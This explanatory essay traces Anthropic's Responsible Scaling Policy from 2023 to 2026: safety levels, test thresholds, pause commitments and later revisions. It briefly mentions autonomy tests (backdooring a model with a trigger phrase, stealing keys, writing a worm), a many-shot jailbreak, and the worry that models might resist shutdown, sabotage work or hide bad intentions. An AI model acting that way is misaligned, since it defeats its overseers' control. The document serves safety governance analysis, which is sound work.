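# How Anthropic's leaders have explained the Responsible Scaling Policy

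## The policy and the people who have explained it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, sets safeguards for those models according to the capabilities they demonstrate in tests. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable, mostly by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Two competitors followed with similar documents, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

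The policy covers only catastrophes. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which an AI model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. The company was concerned that someone might cause such a catastrophe by misusing a model, say to make a biological weapon, or that a model might become independent enough to spread and cause one that nobody intended. Anthropic deals with bias, misinformation and privacy elsewhere.

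Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, explained the policy at length to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. The interview was recorded on 30 May 2024 and released on 22 August. Wiblin dates the policy to October 2023, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives 19 September 2023. Joseph was describing version 1.0, which was eight months old at the recording and still in force when the episode came out. He had not run the tests on Claude 3, the newest model at the time, but he had to plan its training around them.

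### Safety levels

Version 1.0 rests on a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. Strictly speaking, a level is a set of safeguards. People at Anthropic also used the label for models, so that "an ASL-3 model" meant one capable enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. In mid-2024 the ladder looked like this:

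| Level | What the model can do | To store it | To release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | No requirements | No requirements |
| ASL-2, including Claude 3 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
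| ASL-3, still ahead | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low-level ability to act on its own | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and that states can beat only at significant expense | Expert attempts to extract catastrophic help must fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | No definition yet | No definition yet | No definition yet |

Storing and releasing have separate columns because they carry different dangers. Customers may misuse a model that the company releases. But an unreleased model is also dangerous if someone can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can then run it without restrictions. Joseph argued that a developer is responsible for its own use of a model and for "what someone else can do with your models".

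The distinction also determined what had to stop when safeguards were missing. Anthropic could not train a model into the next level without that level's storage safeguards, and could not deploy it without the release safeguards. The company could therefore have enough safeguards to finish training a model but not enough to release it to customers. The rules also covered use by Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, the company had to log employees' prompts and the model's responses, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for abnormal activity.

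The written release standard for ASL-3 required the model to withstand red-teaming with all its protections switched on. Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help out of the model, and the standard required that they fail. Joseph added that the company would have to repeat the red-teaming for each way of offering the model, so adding image input, for example, meant red-teaming image input.

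Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. Joseph said in May 2024 that colleagues were still discussing ASL-4. The ability to greatly speed up AI research was one candidate for the list of dangerous abilities, and protection against more sophisticated thieves was one likely safeguard.

### Red lines and yellow lines

Joseph defined a red-line capability as an ability dangerous enough that Anthropic should not train a model to have it until the next safeguards were in place. He gave three examples for ASL-3. A non-expert with the model might find it as easy as an expert would to make a weapon that kills many people. The model might help with a really large cyberattack. Or it might manage tasks that are precursors to operating autonomously, an area he said was harder to pin down.

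A positive result on a direct test for a red-line capability means the dangerous model already exists, so Anthropic tested for something easier. Joseph called these easier tests yellow lines; the term in the written policy is "warning signs". The gap between passing a yellow-line evaluation and reaching a red line is the safety buffer, which Anthropic aimed to set at a factor of six in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power). The company committed to running the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, in the middle of training if necessary, and also every three months to catch gains from better ways of refining and using a model.

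For Claude 3 the biology tests began with multiple-choice questions. They were a crude screen, as Joseph conceded, but a model that did no better on them than earlier ones probably could not help a weapon-maker much. Then came trials in which people attempted relevant tasks with either Claude or a search engine, and staff looked at whether Claude gave a significant advantage. The autonomy tests were practical exercises:

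- planting an exploitable flaw in a popular open-source program
- retraining another language model so that a secret phrase triggers a fixed response
- stealing an access key from a mock-up of Anthropic's own service
- writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines

Under version 1.0, a model that succeeded on half of the listed autonomy tasks would have reached ASL-3. Claude 3 stayed at ASL-2. It was the first model to go through the process, and staff had to create many of the tests as well as run them.

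These tests measured what a model could do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. Claude 3 would refuse a plain request for help with a bioweapon, but anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if it could reach the dangerous abilities with further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Joseph wanted the company's best researchers on it, since a half-hearted attempt could make a dangerous model look safe.

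### What happens when a model passes a yellow line

Joseph described three things that could happen if a successor to Claude 3 passed a yellow-line evaluation partway through training. In this scenario, the model does very well on the biology questions, and volunteers who use it finish their tasks far more successfully than volunteers with a search engine.

The test may have been poor. Staff might look closer and find that the model recites textbook facts but cannot help with the practical steps that stop most would-be weapon-makers. Anthropic would then explain the mistake in the policy to its board of directors and propose tests that measure the danger better. The written rules required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, before approving such a change, and required Anthropic to publish the change before training resumed.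 Finding that the test was wrong is also the most convenient result for the company, which is presumably one reason the decision did not rest with the people training the model.

Alternatively, the model may really be near the red line, and Anthropic may have done its preparation. In that case, Anthropic switches on the ASL-3 safeguards and carries on. The tighter security around the weights has to be active before training continues. Red-teamers start work before release, and if the model gives them serious help with a weapon, Anthropic keeps it inside the company until the protections improve.

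In the remaining case, the model is dangerous and Anthropic is not ready. If the company does not know how to secure such models, Joseph said, "we should stop training". If it can secure them but cannot release them safely, it should withhold them until it can.

The written policy was stricter than Joseph's account of it on one point. He presented the buffer as time to work out what a positive result meant, though he added that the company should have its precautions ready early enough to avoid a pause. Version 1.0 let training continue after a positive result only if the next level's storage safeguards already existed. Otherwise Anthropic had to pause before investigating, so even a false alarm would have halted training.

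The document also covered two mishaps that Joseph did not go into. If a model had passed the red line during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior people, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency.

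Stopping was thus an explicit part of the design, and Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to stop. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic could loosen the restrictions substantially in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, interprets the original document the same way.

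### Versions

The main dates are these:

- 19 September 2023: version 1.0 takes effect.
- 15 October 2024: version 2.0. Anthropic drops tests fixed in advance and requires its staff to make a case that a model is far enough from the dangerous thresholds. "ASL" now refers only to safeguards.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.
- 24 February 2026: version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic gives up the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and introduces Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.
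- 8 July 2026: version 3.4.

Anthropic's (2026) policy page also lists versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, which made narrower changes. Version 3.4 appears to be in force now. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), still linked to it as the current policy on 12 November 2026.

The procedure Joseph described lasted less than eight weeks after his interview was released. Version 2.0 still included the commitment behind it, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic kept that commitment until February 2026.

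### The speakers and their interests

Joseph began by saying that designing the policy was not his direct role and that colleagues knew its finer points better. In 2024 he managed more than 40 people and was responsible for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and which takes most of the computing power. He is therefore a better source on how the policy affected daily planning than on why Anthropic chose a particular threshold. A pause would also have stopped his own team's work. Wiblin's introduction calls him one of Anthropic's original co-founders, but in the interview Wiblin places him in the small group that left OpenAI alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei. The second description is more accurate, because Anthropic generally gives the title of co-founder to seven people and Joseph is not among them.

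Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the seven and was much closer to the drafting. By his own account, he spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch and came up with the system of safety levels. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, is the chief science officer. In 2024 he also became Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member accountable for carrying out the policy. Evan Hubinger defended such policies in 2023 as a safety researcher at Anthropic and later led a team there that looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work.

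In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and was trying to get AI companies to adopt policies of this kind. He disclosed that year that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He therefore already had family and financial ties to Anthropic when he made his early arguments for these policies, before he joined the company.

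All five have worked for Anthropic, and all had reason to want its policy to look both responsible and commercially sound. The money at stake is much greater now than when Joseph spoke. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator, and it now has to describe its safety policy to investors.

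## The case for tying safeguards to tests, 2023 to 2024

When Joseph gave his interview, the policy had not yet made Anthropic hold back a model. The case for it therefore rested mostly on predictions about how sceptics, Anthropic's staff, rival companies and legislators would behave.

### Agreement with sceptics

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that his first reason for liking the policy was that it separates whether an AI is dangerous from what to do if it is. Many people see no point in precautions because they doubt that models will ever be able to cause a catastrophe. They can still accept a rule of the form "if tests show that a model can do X, take precautions Y". If they are right about the models, the tests never come back positive and the rule imposes very little burden.

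In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) applied similar reasoning to people who want developers to publish model weights, and to people who doubt that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans can. Both groups have less to object to if restrictions begin only at a threshold of capability. He also argued that companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already have, so it is easier to get a commitment before the restrictions take effect. This is also a reason to be wary of such commitments, because a company that agreed because the restrictions were still in the future has not yet shown that it will follow them once they apply.

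Amodei was more concerned with credibility. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he compared the risks to ghosts, because they did not exist yet but were approaching fast. "It's actually dangerous to cry wolf," he said. If Anthropic put heavy burdens on plainly harmless models, he argued, it would antagonise people and lose its say in the debate. Tests would let it save its strictest measures for a model it could show to be dangerous.

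Wiblin asked whether any sceptics had come round. Joseph conceded that some still saw no reason to think about the subject at all, but noted that OpenAI and Google were publishing similar policies. This is weak evidence for his argument, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were hardly sceptics. Both had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Agreement on the form of the rule also leaves the details of the tests open. People who think the danger is remote have little reason to argue over those details until a model passes a test, and the old dispute may well return then.

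### Commercial pressure on safety work

Joseph's second argument was that the policy puts safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. Once a model reaches ASL-3, Anthropic cannot sell it until the safeguards work, so an unfinished safeguard blocks revenue just as an unfinished product does. Joseph also liked that the policy sets a standard of success, which Anthropic cannot meet just by spending a certain sum on safety or trying hard.

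Amodei gave similar advice at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He said companies should build the policy's requirements into their product and research plans and make clear to staff that a missed safety deadline would hold up training and releases. At Anthropic, the teams working on security, red-teaming and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

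Joseph offered two pieces of evidence that the pressure was real. Someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when ASL-3 would arrive, because the team's deadline was a capability rather than a date. He also said that 8% of Anthropic's staff worked on security. The weekly question suggests that safety staff felt a deadline, but the 8% is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives the same figure for "security-adjacent areas" and credits the policy with helping the security team set priorities. But Anthropic expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, and Joseph mentioned the theft of intellectual property. A company with secrets worth stealing would hire security staff even without such a policy. Neither source gives a figure from before September 2023 for comparison.

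The pressure can also work against safety, because a team that is holding up a release has a reason to finish its safeguard but also a reason to declare an unfinished one good enough. In *Reflections*, Anthropic explained that it had decided in advance which test results would count as intolerable, partly to keep pressure to ship from eroding its standards, and accepted that the resulting thresholds might be crude. Whether the incentives worked in practice became a central question in 2026.

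Kaplan (2023) added in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, a submission to the US Senate, that during a pause Anthropic could use its best models from the level below to help build the next level's safeguards. Solving the safety problem would "unlock further scaling". If this approach works, better models would lead to shorter pauses.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI full time, raised a problem with a similar OpenAI plan. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), he argued that anyone who can build an AI safety researcher can also build an AI that makes models more capable. The point applies to Kaplan's suggestion too, because the ability to speed up AI research was a candidate trigger for ASL-4. The most useful assistants might therefore need safeguards that did not exist yet.

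### When to act

Amodei said in his summit speech that the computing power available for AI was growing about eightfold a year, and that models improved fairly predictably as a result. But he said nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A company in that situation has to test often and decide beforehand how it will respond.

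Joseph claimed that yellow-line evaluations would give enough warning. He said that a gap of a week of training between a yellow line and a red line would be really scary, but that Anthropic had set its tests far enough ahead to leave time to adjust. The safety buffer is a factor of six, and computing power takes about ten months to increase that much at the growth rate Amodei gave. The real margin would be shorter, because better algorithms also add to effective compute. A company could also use up the whole buffer in a single training run if it made a big jump in scale.

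If the warning does come early enough, burdensome measures can wait. Anthropic would avoid eight years of unnecessary safeguards if, for example, Joseph expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten. Much of the burden is disruption. According to *Reflections*, ASL-3 security would change every aspect of employees' daily work, with temporary permissions and more than one person approving access. Testing is less of a burden. Joseph did not know the exact figures, but he thought the computing costs were fairly low and that most of the expense was staff time.

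Wiblin objected that Anthropic should already be practising the safeguards. He argued that preparing a measure does not give a company the "gritty experience" of using it every day, and that there may be no time to fix its faults once it is needed. He also raised the counterargument that this would be enormously expensive and would look absurd given what Claude 3 could do. Joseph largely agreed with the counterargument. He said that if a company treats harmless models as dangerous, people lose the benefits of the technology and conclude that the company is crazy. He added that Anthropic was already doing research for levels beyond the next one.

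He was more willing to practise the tests. He had been confident that Claude 3 was not catastrophically dangerous, since it was only slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been out for a long time, so putting it through the whole process felt "kind of silly". But mistakes do little damage while models are harmless, and he thought practice would make serious mistakes rarer later. Staff did learn from the practice. *Reflections* reports, for instance, that trials comparing Claude with a search engine gave meaningful results only with good expert baselines and enough participants.

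Wiblin was applying the same reasoning to safeguards, and Joseph objected mainly to the burden. That is a fair objection to a full rehearsal, but neither of them discussed a partial one. Switching on ASL-3 protections for a single team or product would have been much less of a burden.

Joseph expected safety research to be best targeted in the final year before AGI, when researchers could study systems close to the ones that worried them. But they would also have the least time then. Some research has to be done in sequence, because each result shapes the next experiment, so a company cannot leave all of it until the end.

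### Pausing now or later

Some campaigners wanted AI companies to stop training more powerful models immediately. Joseph saw the appeal, since it is reasonable to ask people who fear a technology why they are building it. But he objected that most developers would refuse, because in 2024 the benefits of AI products were obvious and the catastrophic risks were not. He thought only the companies most worried about safety would stop, leaving AI development to those that worried less.

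He was open to a pause later, when a company might have clear test results showing a catastrophically dangerous ability and a record of the safeguards it had tried and why they had failed. He thought this evidence would persuade far more people than a general warning, and that a pause would be most valuable then.

Hubinger argued that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. In his view, someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, and even that could be written as a scaling policy with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. He complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy to offer.

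Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, described a full pause that would cover larger models, much of the hardware for training them and major advances in algorithms. The pause would end when developers clearly knew how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before they went beyond that point. He thought it plausible that this sequence of pauses and small advances should last decades or more. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would keep scaling until a test gave it reason to stop, whereas under Karnofsky's full pause developers would wait until they had good reason to go on.

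Mowshowitz agreed with Joseph that there was almost no chance of a pause in 2024, but he still wanted people to campaign for one. He told 80,000 Hours that in a crisis governments use blunt measures that have already been proposed, as they do with fiscal stimulus. Someone therefore has to work out how a pause would operate, and get officials used to the idea, well before it is needed. A scaling policy's tests and thresholds could supply some of this groundwork, though the policy gives nobody the power to stop a rival.

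A later pause, triggered by test results, would share the weakness Joseph saw in an immediate one. If Anthropic's tests came back positive and other companies carried on, the most careful developer would again be the one to stop. Joseph was betting that the evidence would change minds. He said that people reject a pause now because they do not believe in the danger, and that nobody wants to be the company that caused a disaster or the government that allowed it. Wiblin, who had been more pessimistic, brought up "sleepwalk bias", the commentator Stefan Schubert's term for assuming that people in the future will fail to act on an obvious problem. But a bad test result inside one company is much less obvious than a disaster, and competitors would have to trust the test despite commercial reasons not to.

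### Preparing the ground for regulation

None of the speakers presented the policy as a replacement for law. Joseph said that only regulation could deal with developers who had no such policy. But in 2024, nobody knew which tests a law should require. He hoped that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each try their own approach and report the results, and that policymakers would then base rules on those results.

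Amodei told the summit that these policies were a prototype for regulation. He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's version into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries built on one another's ideas, and governments turned the best of them into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. Kaplan said in his Senate statement that early versions would show how to turn safety from a high-level idea into procedures that a fast-moving technical company can follow.

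Hubinger described a political route in which companies would first promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would then make such promises compulsory. He considered voluntary commitments one of the most effective ways to begin. Once 80% of companies have accepted a standard and the other 20% are going ahead without it, he argued, a government can see both the problem and the solution. He also thought that early successes bring influence, just as American presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more.

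He believed that researchers could already find out, with careful work, what a model was able to do, but could not yet reliably tell what it would try to do, such as whether it would ever resist being shut down. He deliberately left this gap in his plan and wanted companies to admit it openly in their policies. A developer whose models might be capable of taking over would then have to stop until researchers understood models well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. This would shift money and staff from scaling to interpretability.

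A commenter looking back at the post in early 2025 doubted that voluntary policies would lead companies to pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The commenter also saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt good policies if dangerous AI came soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet set out its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger replied that government action was the second step of his plan. The post did include that step, so the plan fails if governments do not act.

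Letting companies experiment before passing laws also takes time. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. If he is right, legislators who wait for companies to finish experimenting may act too late.

### Training frontier models at all

All of this assumes that a company worried about catastrophe should be building frontier models, the most capable of their time. Mowshowitz thought that most people who share the worry should have nothing to do with such work. He estimated that perhaps 2,000 people were pushing the frontier forward, and argued that, if AI is as dangerous as he believes, no other job does as much harm for the effort. He also argued that each new recruit speeds up the work rather than filling a job someone else would have done, because leading AI companies hire almost everyone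 they can find who is good enough.

He made a partial exception for Anthropic, where he thought a concerned person could reasonably take a job if they investigated carefully first and were ready to quit. But he also told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic might end up doing more harm than good, because it made the competition more intense.

Wiblin put the objection to Joseph, whose job was to train these models. Joseph agreed that people should not take such jobs mainly to gain experience for later safety work, because he thought the field was growing so fast that the best time to have an impact was now. But he disagreed that safety and capabilities were separate tracks. Anthropic's safety researchers had recently shown that a prompt containing a very large number of examples could get models, including Claude, to do things they were supposed to refuse. They could discover this only because newer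 models could take in very long prompts.

Kaplan had made the general case to the Senate, arguing that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. He said that only a company that develops the models itself can do some of this research. He acknowledged that safety-minded work might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act.

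Wiblin suggested that there was still plenty to learn from Claude 3 without training Claude 4. Mowshowitz had mocked the opposing view by describing a man sweating over two red buttons, labelled "we can't make progress until we have better capabilities" and "we're already making good progress". Joseph's position was not quite as contradictory, because he thought there was a lot to do with current models and that later ones would allow better-targeted work. But this makes the next model useful for safety but not essential, and its usefulness has to be weighed against whatever it adds to the race.

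Joseph also found his colleagues' views reassuring. Early in the work on Claude 3 Opus, his team lacked the people for a critical research project. Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, took it on during a company retreat and worked on it for two weeks with most of his team. Joseph thought this showed that the safety staff also wanted Anthropic at the frontier. Their agreement does not show that they were right, and researchers who disagreed were less likely to work at Anthropic.

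His defence ultimately relied on a guess that if Anthropic disappeared, or if its staff all went to work for competitors, the other companies would not slow down and become far more cautious. He said that if he believed they would, Anthropic would probably be doing something wrong.

Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic could have released a model just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but waited, in part because it was not sure it wanted to start a race. The race started anyway, which supports Joseph's view that rivals do not wait. But the decision to wait made sense only if Anthropic's leaders thought a single release could change everyone's pace. Joseph believed that commercial pressure after ChatGPT was already so strong that Anthropic added less to it, though he admitted he did not know how much.

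The thought experiment also rebuts a stronger claim than the one Mowshowitz made. Without Anthropic, the other companies might carry on, but somewhat more slowly with one fewer strong competitor. Joseph's defence also assumes that Anthropic's example does a good deal for safety while its competition does little to speed up its rivals. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had followed Anthropic's scaling policy within months. British officials were also calling for such policies, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. But if it had enough influence to change its rivals' safety policies, it probably had enough to affect their release dates. Joseph believed the good outweighed the harm, but he said you could not really add it all up, except roughly in your own mind.

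## The case against promising to pause alone, 2026

Joseph had hoped that bad test results would persuade other companies to stop as well. Anthropic no longer relied on that hope in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, and gave up its promise to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

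Kaplan gave TIME magazine the same reason that day. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted his remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep the risk low. By version 3.4, in July, the two lists were roughly these:

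| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
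| Sabotage important work from inside, for instance at an AI company | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical development work; test alignment; get outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users and thieves, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

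In its recommendations, Anthropic asked for arguments because it no longer thought it could list the right controls for future models in advance. It wants outside bodies, such as regulators, to judge whether the arguments are good enough.

Two new documents now support the plan. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic may revise these goals but says it will try not to lower one just because it cannot meet it. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover the models Anthropic sells as well as its more dangerous internal ones. Anthropic must use these reports to estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If it wants to go ahead with a high-risk model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, it must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. In that case, the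 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has reached the last row of the table and the report's public version leaves out important information. Since April, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. It will hold back a model that automates AI research if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but may not delay.

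Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, and now begins with weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals are careful or far behind. No existing safeguard became weaker, but security against state-level theft of model weights went from a promise to a recommendation.

### What the policy did inside Anthropic

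The worry about lax competitors dated from the policy's start in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic also had experience of working under it. Karnofsky (2026) described that experience in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the release, speaking for himself rather than the company. He had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, began pushing for the change a month later and led the drafting. He was therefore defending his own work, though he also criticised goals he had once promoted.

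Karnofsky counted resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) as a partial success. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, largely because of the policy. Karnofsky thought it mattered just as much that the policy got different parts of the company to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous, and Karnofsky doubted they would have managed to cooperate without a published goal.

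He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A commenter on his post was more sceptical and guessed that about ten hours' work would still get past any model's protections, a small fraction of the time needed to make a biological weapon. The commenter said they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

The effect on security was mixed. Anthropic expanded its security staff and focused much of its effort on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow the copying of large files such as model weights. But employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled insiders with authorised access, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met without the new limits. He worried that the focus on weights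 had distracted from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

At ASL-4, the policy's incentives began to work against safety. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years. The goal was so distant that it no longer created the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

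This complicates Joseph's argument that the policy would put safety teams under useful commercial pressure. A deadline can speed up a team that can meet it, but a team with no hope of doing so gains more by arguing that the deadline has not arrived. Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, so he had a reason to stress its faults. But he was admitting that his employer's risk assessments were under pressure, which a company would not normally advertise.

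He concluded that a public safety goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning worth the effort even if circumstances change. The old goals came from an abstract estimate of what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could achieve them. He compared this to running a five-kilometre race, which he would finish faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record. The third condition is the hardest to check. For instance, strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics may be worth less than moderate resistance on many.

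There is some early evidence for the new approach, though it covers only one goal and Anthropic assessed the result itself. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find them). It was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September.

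Nobody yet knows whether such goals will work as well without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky thought they could, because he believed most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly backed a goal. Missing a goal would still embarrass the company and count against people in performance reviews. But his best example, the work on jailbreaks, took place while the threat was still in place, so the effect of the goal can't be separated from the effect of the threat.

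### The grey zone

Karnofsky's argument against a promise to pause depends on what he called the "grey zone", the period when a company can no longer make a good case that the risk from a model is low but cannot yet make a broadly convincing case that it is high. He expected companies to spend a long time in this zone.

His example was Anthropic's switch to ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company switched because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its model would not help a novice make a weapon. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

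The old promise would have taken effect at the beginning of the grey zone, when the company had doubts but little proof. Joseph's case for a later pause relied on the kind of evidence that comes at the end of that zone. If Anthropic had paused in between, it could have told competitors and governments only that it could not rule out a danger. Karnofsky thought this would look like crying wolf, make Anthropic seem deluded, and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

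He was generalising from one kind of danger, which is hard to measure because researchers have to see how much a model helps real people with difficult practical work. Evidence about hacking came faster. By June, Amodei thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved beyond doubt that AI models mattered to national security, and by September he was citing a real incident. The grey zone may therefore be short for dangers that become publicly visible.

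A long grey zone also does not show that a developer should keep going while it lasts. Under the full pause that Karnofsky described in 2023, doubt alone would have been enough reason to wait. He has shown that policymakers are unwilling to adopt that rule and that one company gains little by following it alone, but not that the rule is wrong.

### Signals to rivals and governments

Karnofsky expected critics to say that Anthropic was signalling a race to the bottom by being the first to give up the promise openly. He replied that the promise did little good at any company, because it distorts the plans of companies that care about safety and the rest will drop it as soon as it becomes a burden. He thought dropping it at the last moment, under pressure, would send a worse signal than a reasoned revision beforehand.

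He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would simply treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He still thought one company could be right to pause in some circumstances. He had written a private document about them, but had little confidence that he could turn them into a rule.

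Karnofsky thought officials might conclude from the change that companies' safety recommendations are empty, since the companies do not follow them, or that safety cannot be left to the companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true and saw little value in hiding either. But he had also noticed that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do. By that reasoning, a law that imposes pauses becomes harder to pass once no developer promises to pause. He answered that no leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a promise anyway.

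Williams and Freund at GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause alone and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping it, because relying on the escape clause would have encouraged the company to play down how much risk it was adding. Their main worry was that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since publishing a worrying Risk Report would never cause as much alarm as breaking a promise. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by then, and some might copy the looser promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, as Anthropic says, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

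### Amodei's call for binding rules

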